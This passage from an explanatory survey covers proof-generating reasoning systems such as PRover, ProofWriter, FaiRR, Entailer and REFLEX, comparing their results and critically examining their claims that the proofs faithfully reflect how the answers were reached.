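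Training minimises the sum of three losses, L = L_answer + L_node + L_edge. Each is a cross-entropy, which grows as the module's probability for the correct label falls. The edge loss excludes edges that no proof could contain, such as an edge from one fact to another.

When PRover answers a new question, it fixes the nodes first and then chooses the edges by integer linear programming, a method for finding the best set of whole-number choices under constraints. If φᵢⱼ is the predicted probability of an edge and eᵢⱼ is 1 when the proof includes it and 0 when it doesn't, the solver maximises

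```
Σ [ φᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ + (1 − φᵢⱼ)(1 − eᵢⱼ) ]
```

Without constraints, the solver would keep every edge with a probability above 0.5. Suppose that leaves the proof in two pieces, and the most likely edge between them has a probability of 0.4. Including that edge lowers its contribution from 0.6 to 0.4, but the solver includes it anyway because it must return a connected graph. To enforce connectivity in a proof with n nodes, the program sends n units of flow into one node and lets each node drain one unit. All the flow can drain only if it can reach every node.

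The connectivity constraint rarely matters, since only 57 proofs were disconnected without it. Removing all the constraints, in both training and inference, lowered proof accuracy from 87.1% to 81.9%. The next table gives PRover's results by depth. A proof counts as correct only if it exactly matches one of the known proofs. The last column is the difference between answer accuracy and the accuracy for getting both the answer and the proof right.

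| Depth | Answer correct (%) | Proof correct (%) | Both correct (%) | Right answer, wrong proof (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 34.2 |
| All | 99.3 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 12.2 |

The scoring is strict. At depth 5, PRover finds six of a proof's seven edges on average, which means many of the proofs marked wrong are nearly right.

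Training on proofs seems to improve answer accuracy when the test differs from the training data. On Birds-Electricity, a set of questions about hand-written rules for birds and circuits, PRover answered 86.5% correctly and RuleTaker 80.1%. PRover's proofs were correct 80.7% of the time. When both systems trained only on depth 0, PRover scored 68.7% on questions up to depth 5 and RuleTaker 53.5%. The three losses all adjust the same encoder, so learning to predict proofs changes the vectors that the answer module uses.

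### What the agreement is worth

That influence ends with training. Deleting the node and edge modules from the finished system would not change any answer, because the answer module never receives their output. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they could have conditioned the answer on the proof. They argue that the answers and proofs are still consistent, because the percentage of questions with both correct matches the percentage with a correct proof.

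But the two percentages could hardly have differed, because when 99.3% of answers and 87.1% of proofs are correct, both must be correct for between 86.4% and 87.1% of questions. A fairer test needs a model that often answers incorrectly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, trained PRover on only 1,000 questions. Its answers were then correct 51.3% of the time, its proofs 28.0%, and both together 15.0%. If a correct proof made a correct answer no more likely, we would expect both to be correct 14.4% of the time (0.513 × 28.0%). With so few training questions, the proof modules had learned something, but the answer module had learned almost nothing.

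A well-trained PRover could still be consistent for a better reason, if its encoder works out which sentences matter and both predictions draw on that. To find out what the answer depends on, Clark and colleagues deleted each fact or rule in turn and recorded whether the answer flipped. Saha and colleagues repeated the test with PRover on questions without negation. They called a sentence critical if every correct proof contains it. For 78.1% of questions with PRover and 74.5% with RuleTaker, the answer flipped when any critical sentence was deleted and for no other deletion. Deleting a critical sentence left the answer unchanged about 13% of the time for both models.

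So PRover's answers mostly depend on the right premises, but the answers of a classifier never trained on proofs do so almost as often. The test also compares the flips with the dataset's proofs instead of the proof PRover output, so it is still unknown whether a particular proof matches what its answer depended on.

### PROBR conditions the answer on the proof

Sun and colleagues' own system, PROBR, makes the connection explicit. It assigns a probability to every combination of an answer a, a yes-or-no choice vᵢ for each sentence, and a yes-or-no choice eᵢⱼ for each edge:

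```
p(a, v, e)  ∝  Φ(a) · Πᵢ Φᵢ(vᵢ, a) · Πᵢⱼ Φᵢⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ, a)
```

Each factor Φ is a small table of scores that a network computes from RoBERTa's vectors. Because every factor includes the answer *a*, the choice of nodes and edges can make an answer more or less likely.

Turning these scores into probabilities requires summing them over all combinations of nodes, edges and answer. Three sentences give 3 nodes, 6 possible edges and 1 answer, which is 10 binary choices and 1,024 combinations. Twenty-five sentences give 626 choices, and far too many combinations to enumerate. PROBR therefore uses separate networks to predict each node and edge independently, much as PRover does. It then inserts those predictions into the formula and computes only the probability of the answer given the proof.

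The following table shows results on questions up to depth 5 after training on shallower ones.

| Greatest depth in training | RuleTaker answers (%) | PRover answers (%) | PRover proofs (%) | PROBR answers (%) | PROBR proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 68.7 | 44.4 | 56.9 | 50.7 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 97.7 | 63.9 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 72.6 | 99.9 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 79.1 | 99.9 | 83.2 |
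| 5 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 87.1 | 99.9 | 88.8 |

After training to depth 1, PROBR's answer accuracy was 24 points higher than PRover's, but its proofs were no better. Its proofs also lagged behind its answers on Birds-Electricity, where it got 96.3% of answers right but 79.3% of proofs, slightly fewer proofs than PRover. With a tenth of the training contexts, its answer accuracy there rose to 99.9%, while its proof accuracy fell to 55.4%.

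If the proof were producing the answer, one might expect better answers to need better proofs. A proof with one wrong edge may still carry enough information to settle the answer, so the pattern isn't conclusive. But the formula also permits another explanation. Comparing the probability of "true" with that of "false", given a proof, yields

```
log odds of "true"  =  log [Φ(true) / Φ(false)]  +  terms for each node  +  terms for each edge
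```

The first term depends on the whole input but not on the proof. The other terms also use scores computed from the whole input, and training could make them nearly the same whether or not a sentence is in the proof. PROBR's answer can therefore depend on the proof, but doesn't have to. Giving the trained system a different proof for the same question and checking whether the answer changes would show how much the answer depends on the proof.

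### ProofWriter, in one string or step by step

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) trains T5, a transformer that turns one text into another, in two ways. In the all-at-once mode, the model receives the facts, rules and statement, and writes the answer followed by the whole proof. Because T5 writes from left to right, the answer cannot depend on the proof written after it.

In the iterative mode, ProofWriter receives the facts and rules without the statement. It writes one new conclusion that follows by applying a single rule, along with the sentences it used, and the system adds the conclusion to the facts. This repeats until ProofWriter outputs "None". The system then runs a simple search of the conclusions for the statement or its negation. If neither is there, the answer is "false" under the closed-world assumption, or "unknown" in a version of the task without it.

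The next table uses the version with "unknown" as a possible answer. Both modes trained on questions up to depth 3.

| Depth | All-at-once answers (%) | All-at-once proofs (%) | All-at-once proofs that also pass a step-by-step check (%) | Iterative answers (%) | Iterative proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 71.4 | 66.1 | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 93.7 | 35.1 | 16.4 | 98.8 | 86.4 |

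The all-at-once answers remained much more accurate at depth 5 than the proofs generated with them. Tafjord and colleagues checked the proofs step by step, using the same model to test whether each step's conclusion follows from the sentences it cites. At depth 5, fewer than half of the correct proofs passed. They cited the right facts and rules, but their intermediate conclusions often failed the check.

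The iterative mode also did better on Birds-Electricity, where it got 97.0% of both answers and proofs right, compared with 85.5% of answers and 84.5% of proofs for the all-at-once mode. Both modes got more proofs right there than PRover did, and on ordinary test questions the all-at-once mode got 96.2% of proofs right, compared with 87.1% for PRover. But this version of T5 has 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as RoBERTa, so ProofWriter's lead over PRover may be due as much to its size as to its method. The iterative mode is also wasteful, because it derives everything it can before it looks for the statement.

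Tafjord and colleagues call the iterative proofs faithful "by definition" because they consist of inferences the model made. That is true of the sequence of steps, since a later step can use "Bob is rough" only if an earlier step produced it, but not of what happens within a step, where ProofWriter can draw on every fact and rule and writes the conclusion before citing any support.

Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, found cases where ProofWriter's citations were misleading. Given "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter concluded that Chris is quiet. When the researchers added "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave is quiet, although the input mentioned no Dave, and still cited the rule and the fact about Chris. The cited sentences had not changed, so the conclusion must have depended on the added one. The researchers chose these cases from ones where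 ProofWriter had already made errors, so the cases show that the failure occurs but not how often.

### FaiRR selects before it concludes

Sanyal and colleagues' remedy was to pick the support first and hide everything else. Their system, FaiRR, divides each step among separately trained models:

| Part of FaiRR | What it receives | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule selector (RoBERTa) | The statement, all facts, all rules | One rule, or a signal to stop |
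| Fact selector (RoBERTa) | The statement, the chosen rule, all facts | One or more facts |
| Composer (T5) | The chosen rule and facts only | A new conclusion |
| Solver (text search) | The statement and all conclusions | "True", "false" or "unknown" |

When FaiRR judges "Bob is green", its rule selector might choose "Big people are rough" and its fact selector "Bob is big". The composer receives those two sentences and writes "Bob is rough", which FaiRR adds to the facts for the next round. The proof is a record of what the selectors chose, so FaiRR doesn't have to predict it separately.

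Sanyal and colleagues compared FaiRR with the iterative ProofWriter after training both to depth 3. Each cell gives answer accuracy, then proof accuracy.

| Test | ProofWriter (%) | FaiRR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words, up to depth 3 | 99.8 / 99.7 | 99.2 / 98.8 |
| New names for people and animals | 89.6 / 88.4 | 96.8 / 95.9 |
| New attributes | 97.8 / 97.4 | 96.7 / 95.6 |
| New names and attributes | 94.8 / 93.4 | 95.4 / 94.3 |
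| Familiar words, depth 5 only | 96.5 / 82.3 | 79.2 / 68.1 |

FaiRR clearly did better than ProofWriter with new names, but not with new attributes. Sanyal and colleagues infer that FaiRR relies less on accidental patterns in the names. That doesn't explain why ProofWriter did better when both names and attributes were new than when only the names were. At depth 5, FaiRR did much worse, mainly because its rule selector stopped too soon.

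They also point to how accuracy fell between depths 4 and 5. FaiRR's answer and proof accuracy both dropped by more than 9 points, whereas ProofWriter's answer accuracy dropped by 1 point and its proof accuracy by 11. They take this as a sign that ProofWriter's answers and proofs do not depend on the same reasoning. But the iterative ProofWriter also finds its answer among its own conclusions. When it gets a provable statement right with a wrong proof, it has reached the conclusion but cited the wrong sentences at some step. FaiRR has a similar gap, with answer accuracy 11 points above proof accuracy at depth 5. If its fact selector picks one fact too many, for example, the proof counts as wrong, but the composer may still generate the correct conclusion.

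The division makes errors easier to trace. In a sample of 50 FaiRR errors, 80% were early stops and 20% were wrong conclusions from the composer. About 20% of ProofWriter's sampled errors were nonsensical outputs, such as invented facts, while FaiRR's sample had none.

### Selection-Inference

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) applied the same idea to a general language model without further training. It used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family in two roles, each prompted with five worked examples. The selection module receives the question and the context (all the facts and rules) and picks the sentences for one reasoning step. The inference module receives only those sentences, without the question, and writes a new fact, which is added to the context. After a fixed number of steps, the last inference is the answer.

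When the selection module could write freely, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had the model score every sentence in the context and chose the most likely one. In a later, trained version, the selection module outputs sentence numbers for the same reason.

On ten sets of logic puzzles, a language model scored 58.75% with Selection-Inference, 41.32% with a chain of thought, and 2.94% when it answered directly. A 280-billion-parameter model with a chain of thought scored 44.03%. The gain of 17 points over chain of thought is a better measure of what separating selection from inference adds than the gain over direct answers, which had to match the exact wording of the correct answer. When the smaller model chose from a list of answers, it scored 57.31%, though a list also makes guessing easier.

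Selection was harder to learn than inference. On ProofWriter's data, the inference module passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection module trained for 40,000 steps and exceeded 80% at most depths. It did worst on the early choices in long proofs, which require planning ahead. Overall accuracy on these puzzles rose from 57.93% to 78.95%.

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) keeps this division. Its selection model can choose statements only from the context, so no step can start from an invented fact. The system adds each inference to the context and uses the last one as the answer.

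### Faithfulness by construction

Creswell and colleagues write that their model "cannot bypass the selection to compute its answer", and Sanyal and colleagues make a similar claim for FaiRR. Both are right insofar as changing an unselected sentence after the selectors have chosen cannot change that step's conclusion. The module that writes the conclusion never receives the unselected sentences. The error about Dave, where an uncited fact altered the conclusion, therefore cannot happen in this form.

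However, this ensures only that the stated premises, together with whatever the module has learned, are enough to produce the conclusion, not that they are necessary. Suppose a selector gives the module three facts that together show that the copper pipe conducts electricity. The module may still reach that conclusion from the word "copper" alone, in which case the recorded step is valid but two of its three premises had no effect. One can test for this by removing the selected sentences one at a time and rerunning the module.

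FaiRR's composer shows that a module's inner workings matter. When Sanyal and colleagues retrained only the composer on examples with new names, FaiRR's accuracy on such names rose from 96.8% to 98.5%. The original composer had learned something about names as well as rules, although it should make no logical difference whether the blue person is called Chris or Charlie. A logic solver in the composer's place would remove this problem, but only if something first translated the English correctly.

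The record also omits the reasons for a selection. Creswell and colleagues describe a puzzle that asks what colour Greg the lion is. If the context mentions both a white lion and a green one, the record shows which of them the model used to infer Greg's colour. They count this as an advantage, since a reader can decide whether to trust the choice. But the selection module receives the question along with the context, so it could select the white lion because the model already tends to answer "white". The record would look the same if the module had picked the white lion at random. ProofWriter's iterative mode is safer here because it derives its conclusions without receiving the statement, so it cannot steer them towards an answer.

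A wrong selection usually leads to a wrong or useless conclusion, even if the other module works well. The record still accurately shows the bad step, so a reader can replace the wrong sentence and rerun the remaining steps. Early stopping is harder to diagnose. When FaiRR's rule selector stops before reaching a provable statement, the system answers "unknown" and gives "None" as the proof. The answer results from the decision to stop, but the proof doesn't show why the selector stopped.

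## Entailment trees, and answers chosen by their support

RuleTaker's puzzles include every rule that a proof needs. Most questions don't, and people can word the facts behind an answer in many ways. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) therefore paid people to write out the support for answers to school science questions as entailment trees. Their collection, EntailmentBank, became training data for networks that write such trees themselves. A later system, Entailer, chooses its answer by comparing the trees it can build for each option.

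### How people built the trees

An entailment tree is a tree-shaped justification graph. Its leaves are facts, its root is a question and its answer rewritten as one statement, and the conclusions in between are new sentences. For example, one step (wording shortened) combines "a mirror is a reflective object" and "reflective objects reflect light" into the conclusion that mirrors reflect light.

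Three trained student annotators wrote the trees. For each question, a program showed them facts that might be relevant from WorldTree, a collection of science and general knowledge. They usually started from the leaves, wrote each intermediate conclusion and added any missing facts. A different person then reviewed the steps. The annotators were told to make one inference per step and to include all the knowledge a young child would need. A step counted as an entailment if "a person would typically infer" its conclusion, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

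Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole set took about 600 paid hours. The set contains 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps, an average of 3.2 steps and 7.6 statements per tree. Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest have 17. Researchers still use the set. For example, *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) splits the trees into single steps to test translations from English into formal logic.

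Dalvi and colleagues defined three tasks. In the easiest, a system receives only the facts in the annotators' tree and must arrange them. Another adds 15 to 20 distractors, which are facts the tree doesn't use. In the full-corpus task, the system must find the facts in the whole collection. All three tasks also supply the correct answer, so the system explains an answer it did not choose.

### Scoring a tree

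The pipe example shows how the scoring works. Suppose the system's tree differs from the annotators' tree only because its last step also cites the paint:

```
facts        sent1  the pipe is copper      sent3  metals conduct electricity
             sent2  copper is a metal       sent4  the pipe is painted green

annotators   sent1 & sent2         ->  int1: the pipe is metal
             int1 & sent3          ->  the pipe conducts electricity

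system       sent1 & sent2         ->  int1: the pipe is metal
             int1 & sent3 & sent4  ->  the pipe conducts electricity
```

The scoring program first matches each intermediate conclusion in the system's tree to the one in the annotators' tree that is supported by the most similar set of leaves. It then computes separate F1 scores for leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions. If the system outputs p items, the annotators have g, and c of them match, F1 is 2c/(p + g).

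- **Leaves:** the system uses four facts, the annotators use three, and three match, so F1 is 6/7, or 86%.
- **Steps:** a step matches only if its inputs are exactly the same. One of two does, so F1 is 50%.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** a conclusion matches if BLEURT, a network trained to rate similarity of meaning, scores the pair above 0.28. The only one here is identical, so F1 is 100%.

The strictest measure is 1 if all three of a tree's F1 scores are 100%, and 0 otherwise. The system's tree gets 0 because it includes one unnecessary premise.

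That is harsh but defensible, since the paint does not belong in a support set. But a correct tree can also fail this measure. Suppose the system combines "copper is a metal" with "metals conduct electricity" to conclude that copper conducts, then adds that the pipe is copper. The tree uses the right three facts and both steps are valid, but neither step has the same inputs as the annotators' steps, so its F1 for steps is zero. When Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 trees from the easiest task by hand, they accepted 58%, while about 35% of trees on that task passed the automatic measure.

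Their baseline, EntailmentWriter, is an 11-billion-parameter T5 that writes the whole tree as one string, like ProofWriter's all-at-once mode. It got these scores on the 340 test questions:

| Task | Leaves, F1 (%) | Steps, F1 (%) | Intermediate conclusions, F1 (%) | Whole tree correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant facts | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| With distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
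| Full corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

The leaf score in the top row means little, because the system received no wrong facts to choose from. In the full-corpus task, EntailmentWriter worked from 25 sentences that a separate search program retrieved. On average, these included only 66.1% of the facts in the annotators' tree, so EntailmentWriter could not have matched many of the trees, however well it used the sentences.

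Dalvi and colleagues also read 100 steps from trees that had failed. They judged 30% of the steps correct and another 13% nearly correct. Of the steps they classed as failures, 41% repeated a premise and 47% did not follow from their cited premises. In the latter, the network had used information from elsewhere in its input without citing it, much as ProofWriter did when it drew a conclusion about Dave.

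### METGEN's separate modules

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, tried to prevent such steps by limiting what the network receives when it writes a conclusion. METGEN divides the work between a controller, which decides which statements to combine, and modules that each perform one kind of inference on two statements. The modules cover three kinds:

| Kind of inference | Premises | Conclusion |
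|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Planets have gravity; Earth is a planet | Earth has gravity |
| Conjunction | Splashes can harm the eyes; splashes happen in experiments | Splashes in experiments can harm the eyes |
| If-then | If stars need something, it matters to them; stars need fusion | Fusion matters to stars |

Each kind also has a module that works backward, inferring a missing premise from the conclusion and the other premise. Given "the pipe conducts electricity" and "metals conduct electricity", it might output "the pipe is metal", which then becomes the statement to prove. In each round, the controller scores the possible steps, the modules carry out the best ones, and the controller keeps the ten most promising partial trees.

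METGEN got 37.0% of whole trees right when given only the relevant facts, 28.0% when distractors were added, and 8.6% in the full-corpus task. A version that used one model for all six modules did almost as well with 9% of EntailmentWriter's parameters. With distractors, METGEN's lead over EntailmentWriter was about eight of the 340 trees, which could be chance. But in the full-corpus task, METGEN got about 29 trees right and EntailmentWriter about 10. METGEN was at a disadvantage because its modules take exactly two premises, and 26% of the annotators' trees contain a step with more.

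The difference was larger in manual checks. Hong and colleagues compared the one-model version with an EntailmentWriter of similar size on the task with distractors. Valid steps rose from 38% with EntailmentWriter to 70% with the one-model version, and steps that relied on a missing premise fell from 17% to 2%. Valid whole trees rose from 26% to 39%, but a version of EntailmentWriter that wrote one step at a time already reached 35%, so most of the gain in whole trees may come from working step by step rather than from the separate modules.

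When Hong and colleagues trained a single module without telling it which kind of inference to perform, the score with distractors fell only from 27.4% to 25.9%. Replacing the controller with a simple rule based on BLEURT scores lowered the score from 28.0% to 3.2%. A better rule might have lowered it less, but choosing which statements to combine seems to be harder than combining them, as it was in Selection-Inference.

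They also found a bug in the official scoring program, which could mark all of a tree's intermediate conclusions as correct when some were missing. Dalvi and colleagues originally reported that EntailmentWriter got every intermediate conclusion right in 52.9% of trees on the easiest task, but revised the figure to 38.5%.

### Entailer picks the option with the best proof

EntailmentWriter and METGEN both start from the correct answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, used proofs to choose the answer instead. Their system first turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement, called a hypothesis. It then sends three kinds of query to a single 11-billion-parameter T5 model:

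| Query | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| What would support this? | A paperclip is made of metal | A paperclip is made of steel; steel is a metal |
| Is this true? | A paperclip is made of steel | 0.995 |
| Do these premises entail this? | The two premises and the hypothesis | 0.998 |

The numbers are the probabilities that the model assigns to the output "true". The premises come from whatever the model learned in training, because no one supplies the facts.

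EntailmentBank contains only good steps, so the model could learn from it to write premises but not to reject bad ones. Tafjord and colleagues therefore had an early version of the model write proofs for wrong answers. In one, the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs led to the conclusion that a rabbit has six legs. Crowdworkers labelled the premises and inferences of 3,673 such proofs, and the final model trained on those labels too.

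For each hypothesis H, Entailer samples up to six sets of premises. It discards any set in which a premise or the entailment scores below 0.5, and keeps the set with the highest product of scores. It then looks for support for the premises themselves:

```
proof score     s_r(H) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × s_e(P ⊢ H)
premise score   s(p)   = the larger of s_d(p) and s_r(p)
```

Here s_d is the model's direct score for a statement, s_e is its score for the entailment from the premises P to the hypothesis H, and s_r is the score of the best proof. Suppose the model gives the hypothesis "a suit of armour conducts electricity" a direct score of 0.60. The premises "a suit of armour is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity" score 0.80 and 0.98, and the entailment scores 0.97. The proof then scores 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.76.

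The premise about the armour is the weak one, so Entailer searches for a proof of it. It finds "a suit of armour is made of steel" at 0.95 and "steel is a metal" at 0.99, with an entailment score of 0.98, so this proof scores 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.92. That is higher than the premise's direct score of 0.80, so Entailer keeps the extra step, and the score of the whole proof rises to 0.92 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.88. If the best proof of "metals conduct electricity" scored 0.90, Entailer would discard that proof and leave the premise as a leaf, because its direct score is higher.

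Suppose a rival option, "a rubber boot conducts electricity", has a direct score of 0.65 but its best proof scores 0.41. Direct answering would choose the boot, but Entailer chooses the armour. Entailer requires every option to have a proof of at least one step, so an option's direct score never counts.

Multiplying the scores favours short proofs, since ten premises at 0.95 come to 0.60 even if the entailment is certain. Taking only the best proof also means that support from separate proofs isn't combined. A second, independent proof that the armour conducts would leave that claim's score at 0.88.

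### Accuracy and human ratings

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA (500 questions) and QuaRTz (557 questions), without training it on either. They compared it with direct answering, in which the same model scores each hypothesis without a proof.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | QuaRTz accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 75.2 | 74.1 |
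| Entailer, proofs up to three steps deep | 75.2 | 75.4 |

The differences aren't significant, so the proofs neither helped nor hurt overall. By 2022, much larger models had already reached 91% on OpenBookQA with worked examples. The proofs also took about six minutes per four-option question on one graphics processor.

Although the totals are equal, many individual answers changed. Entailer got 51 OpenBookQA questions wrong that the direct answer got right, so its proofs must have corrected about as many others. Tafjord and colleagues traced 33% of the 51 failures to a false premise, such as the claim that desert plants grow closer together to conserve water. They attributed 20% to faulty questions and 47% to bad reasoning.

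The most common reasoning fault, found in 20% of the failures, was a proof whose first premise nearly repeated the hypothesis. Such a premise will tend to get about the same score as the hypothesis, so requiring at least one step then adds little to the model's direct judgment of the answer.

Six annotators from the authors' institute compared Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system by two of the same authors. They rated 100 pairs without knowing which system had written each explanation. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations, and that about 90% of Entailer's premises were correct. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

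All 100 questions had correct answers, for which good premises are easier to find. Macaw also lacked Entailer's training in entailment, so the comparison doesn't show how much Entailer's checks on its own premises contributed. The ratings measure validity, relevance and plausibility but not faithfulness.

### "Faithful" and "truthful"

Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's proofs faithful because the answer follows from them, and truthful because they reflect what the model believes. Here "believes" means only that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a statement is true. A truthful proof can therefore have false premises, as the one about desert plants did. The same group uses "truthful" differently in *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023), where it describes factually correct statements, and "honest" describes a system that believes what it says.

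Tafjord and colleagues use "faithful" to mean both that the conclusion follows from the premises and that the proof determined the choice of answer. The model itself judges whether the conclusion follows, and it is sometimes wrong. The second claim is true by construction, because Entailer always picks the option whose proof scores highest. Tafjord and colleagues also tested a combination that picked the most confident answer, with or without a proof. They acknowledge that it loses this guarantee, since its answer was not the one with the best proof on 16.8% of OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions.

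Each score in an Entailer proof is the output of a large neural network, and nothing explains that output. When the model gives "metals conduct electricity" a score of 0.98, the score may reflect general knowledge about metals or how often the words occur together. The model can generate further premises to support this one, but their scores are also unexplained. Entailer stops when further steps no longer raise the score, so the leaves of the proof are the statements the model is most confident about, and the reasons for that confidence remain unknown.

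The checks are not independent either, because the model that writes the premises also judges them. It may accept a false premise for the same reason it wrote it. Like Selection-Inference's selection module, it may also pick premises that fit an answer it already favours. An entailment score can also reflect whether the statements are true instead of whether the premises support the conclusion. Clark and colleagues measured this weakness in OpenAI's GPT models. One of their invalid steps goes from "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts heat" to "armor conducts electricity". All three statements are true, but the premises don't support the conclusion. GPT-4, which is now old and was not the model in Entailer, judged only 42.1% of such steps correctly, worse than guessing.

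A follow-up system, TeachMe, lets users correct the premises. In an example from *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022), TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny, because pennies are copper and magnets attract copper. The user marks the second premise as false, and TeachMe changes its answer to "cannot". It stores such corrections and adds the relevant ones to the model's input for later questions. After real users taught it this way, its performance on new questions improved by more than 15%.

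This correction changes more than the premise, because the model receives "a magnet cannot attract copper" as text, which almost gives away the answer about a copper penny. The changed answer shows that the correction affected the model, but not that the original answer had depended on the false premise.

*Entailer* accepts much of the objection. It describes its definition of belief as one of several possible ones, and mentions a stricter version in which the model must also say "yes" to paraphrases and implications of a statement. It also concedes that the model may confirm contradictory statements, which makes it less clear what the model believes. *BaRDa* adds that calling something a belief is "somewhat meaningless" if the model rejects its consequences. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that revises a model's beliefs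 across many statements, also narrows the claim of faithfulness. It says the explanation is faithful to how the overall system reaches its answer, and makes no claim about the language model's internal reasoning.

That narrower claim is also defensible for Entailer. Given the scores, its proof accurately records why the system preferred one option to another, and a user can see from it which premise to check when the answer is wrong. The proof does not show why the model produced those scores.

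The stricter definition of belief can at least be tested, and Entailer's model often fails to meet it. Kassner and colleagues had the model generate premises for many statements, then tested it on the premises and conclusions separately. When it accepted the premises, it still rejected the conclusion 12% to 14% of the time, depending on the question set. An example would be accepting that armour is metal and that metals conduct, but rejecting that armour conducts. In such cases, Entailer follows the proof instead of the direct answer, although the 51 OpenBookQA failures show that the direct answer is sometimes right.

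## Belief graphs that make a model's answers consistent

Entailer scores each proof separately, so it cannot detect when a proof conflicts with something else the model accepts. A belief graph connects the statements a model accepts or rejects, using the rules the model accepts between them. A separate program can search this graph for conflicts and work out which beliefs to change. The idea draws on truth maintenance systems, which researchers developed for hand-written reasoning programs decades before present language models.

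### Withdrawing a conclusion when a premise falls

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 works alongside another program that does the reasoning. When that program draws a conclusion, the system stores it with its justification and marks it "in", meaning believed. If a pipe believed to be copper turns out to be plastic, the system marks "the pipe is copper" as "out", along with every conclusion that relied on it and has no other justification. "Out" means that the system has no reason left to believe the statement, not that the statement is false.

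Doyle's design keeps a single set of beliefs, which must be consistent, so comparing alternatives means switching back and forth between them. Johan de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed that restriction by labelling each statement with every set of assumptions from which it follows. With the electrician's measurement included, the label for the pipe would look like this:

```
the pipe conducts    { the pipe is copper, copper is a metal, metals conduct }
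                     { a current flowed through the pipe }
```

Each set in the label is a support set, traced back to its starting assumptions. To find out whether the pipe conducts under another list of assumptions, the program only has to check whether that list includes every assumption in at least one of these sets.

When some assumptions lead to a contradiction, the system records them as a "nogood" set and avoids combining them again. In de Kleer's example, assumption A yields b, assumption C yields d, and A and C together yield e. If b and d then turn out to be incompatible, e loses its support, but b still holds under A and d under C. In classical logic, by contrast, one contradiction allows a proof of anything. One of de Kleer's applications was finding faults in electronic circuits, where the assumptions are that individual components work, and a contradiction narrows the fault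 to a particular set of components.

A nogood set shows that at least one assumption must be dropped, but not which one. Language models offer a way to choose, because they attach a confidence to each statement. Doyle's system, however, could rely on reasoning programs that derived their conclusions from the recorded premises, so it could rightly remove a conclusion when a premise was removed. A language model may accept "the pipe conducts" for reasons that no one recorded, and may still accept it after every stated premise has been removed.

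### How REFLEX builds its graph

REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues presented in 2023, adds a belief graph to the same 11-billion-parameter model that Entailer uses. One of their questions is whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes it colder. Like Entailer, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and works backward through its premises, here up to five levels deep. It also adds the negation of each statement ("heating ice will not leave a puddle") and looks for support for that too. All of a question's options share one graph, which has more than 350 nodes on average.

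REFLEX then has the model judge each statement and each inference, as Entailer does, and stores the answers with their confidences. The graph contains three kinds of rule:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Support | If all the premises are true, the conclusion is true |
| Negation | Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true |
| Multiple choice | At least one option is true, and preferably only one |

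In the ice example, the model labeled as true that heating ice melts it, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these premises entail "heating ice will leave a puddle". But it labeled both that conclusion and its negation false. Changing the conclusion's label to "true" resolved both conflicts and gave the right answer to the question.

A belief graph also applies support rules in reverse, whereas a proof passes support only from premises to conclusion. A confident "no" to the conclusion counts against the premises, because if the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false.

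Satisfying every rule may require REFLEX to overrule answers that the model is sure of, so it looks for the cheapest compromise:

```
total cost  =  confidence of each belief it changes, added up
             + confidence of each rule it breaks, added up
```

Finding the true-or-false values with the lowest total penalty is a weighted MaxSAT problem, for which general-purpose solvers exist. If each set of values has a probability proportional to e^(−total penalty), the set with the lowest penalty is also the most probable. REFLEX may break any rule except the one requiring at least one option to be true. Once the solver has finished, REFLEX deletes the support rules that the final beliefs still break and answers from the rest of the graph.

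The solver needs less than a millisecond per question, but each call to the model takes about two seconds. Kassner and colleagues estimate that building a graph takes about 10 seconds if calls at the same depth run in parallel, and several minutes if all calls run one at a time.

### A repair, and how it can go wrong

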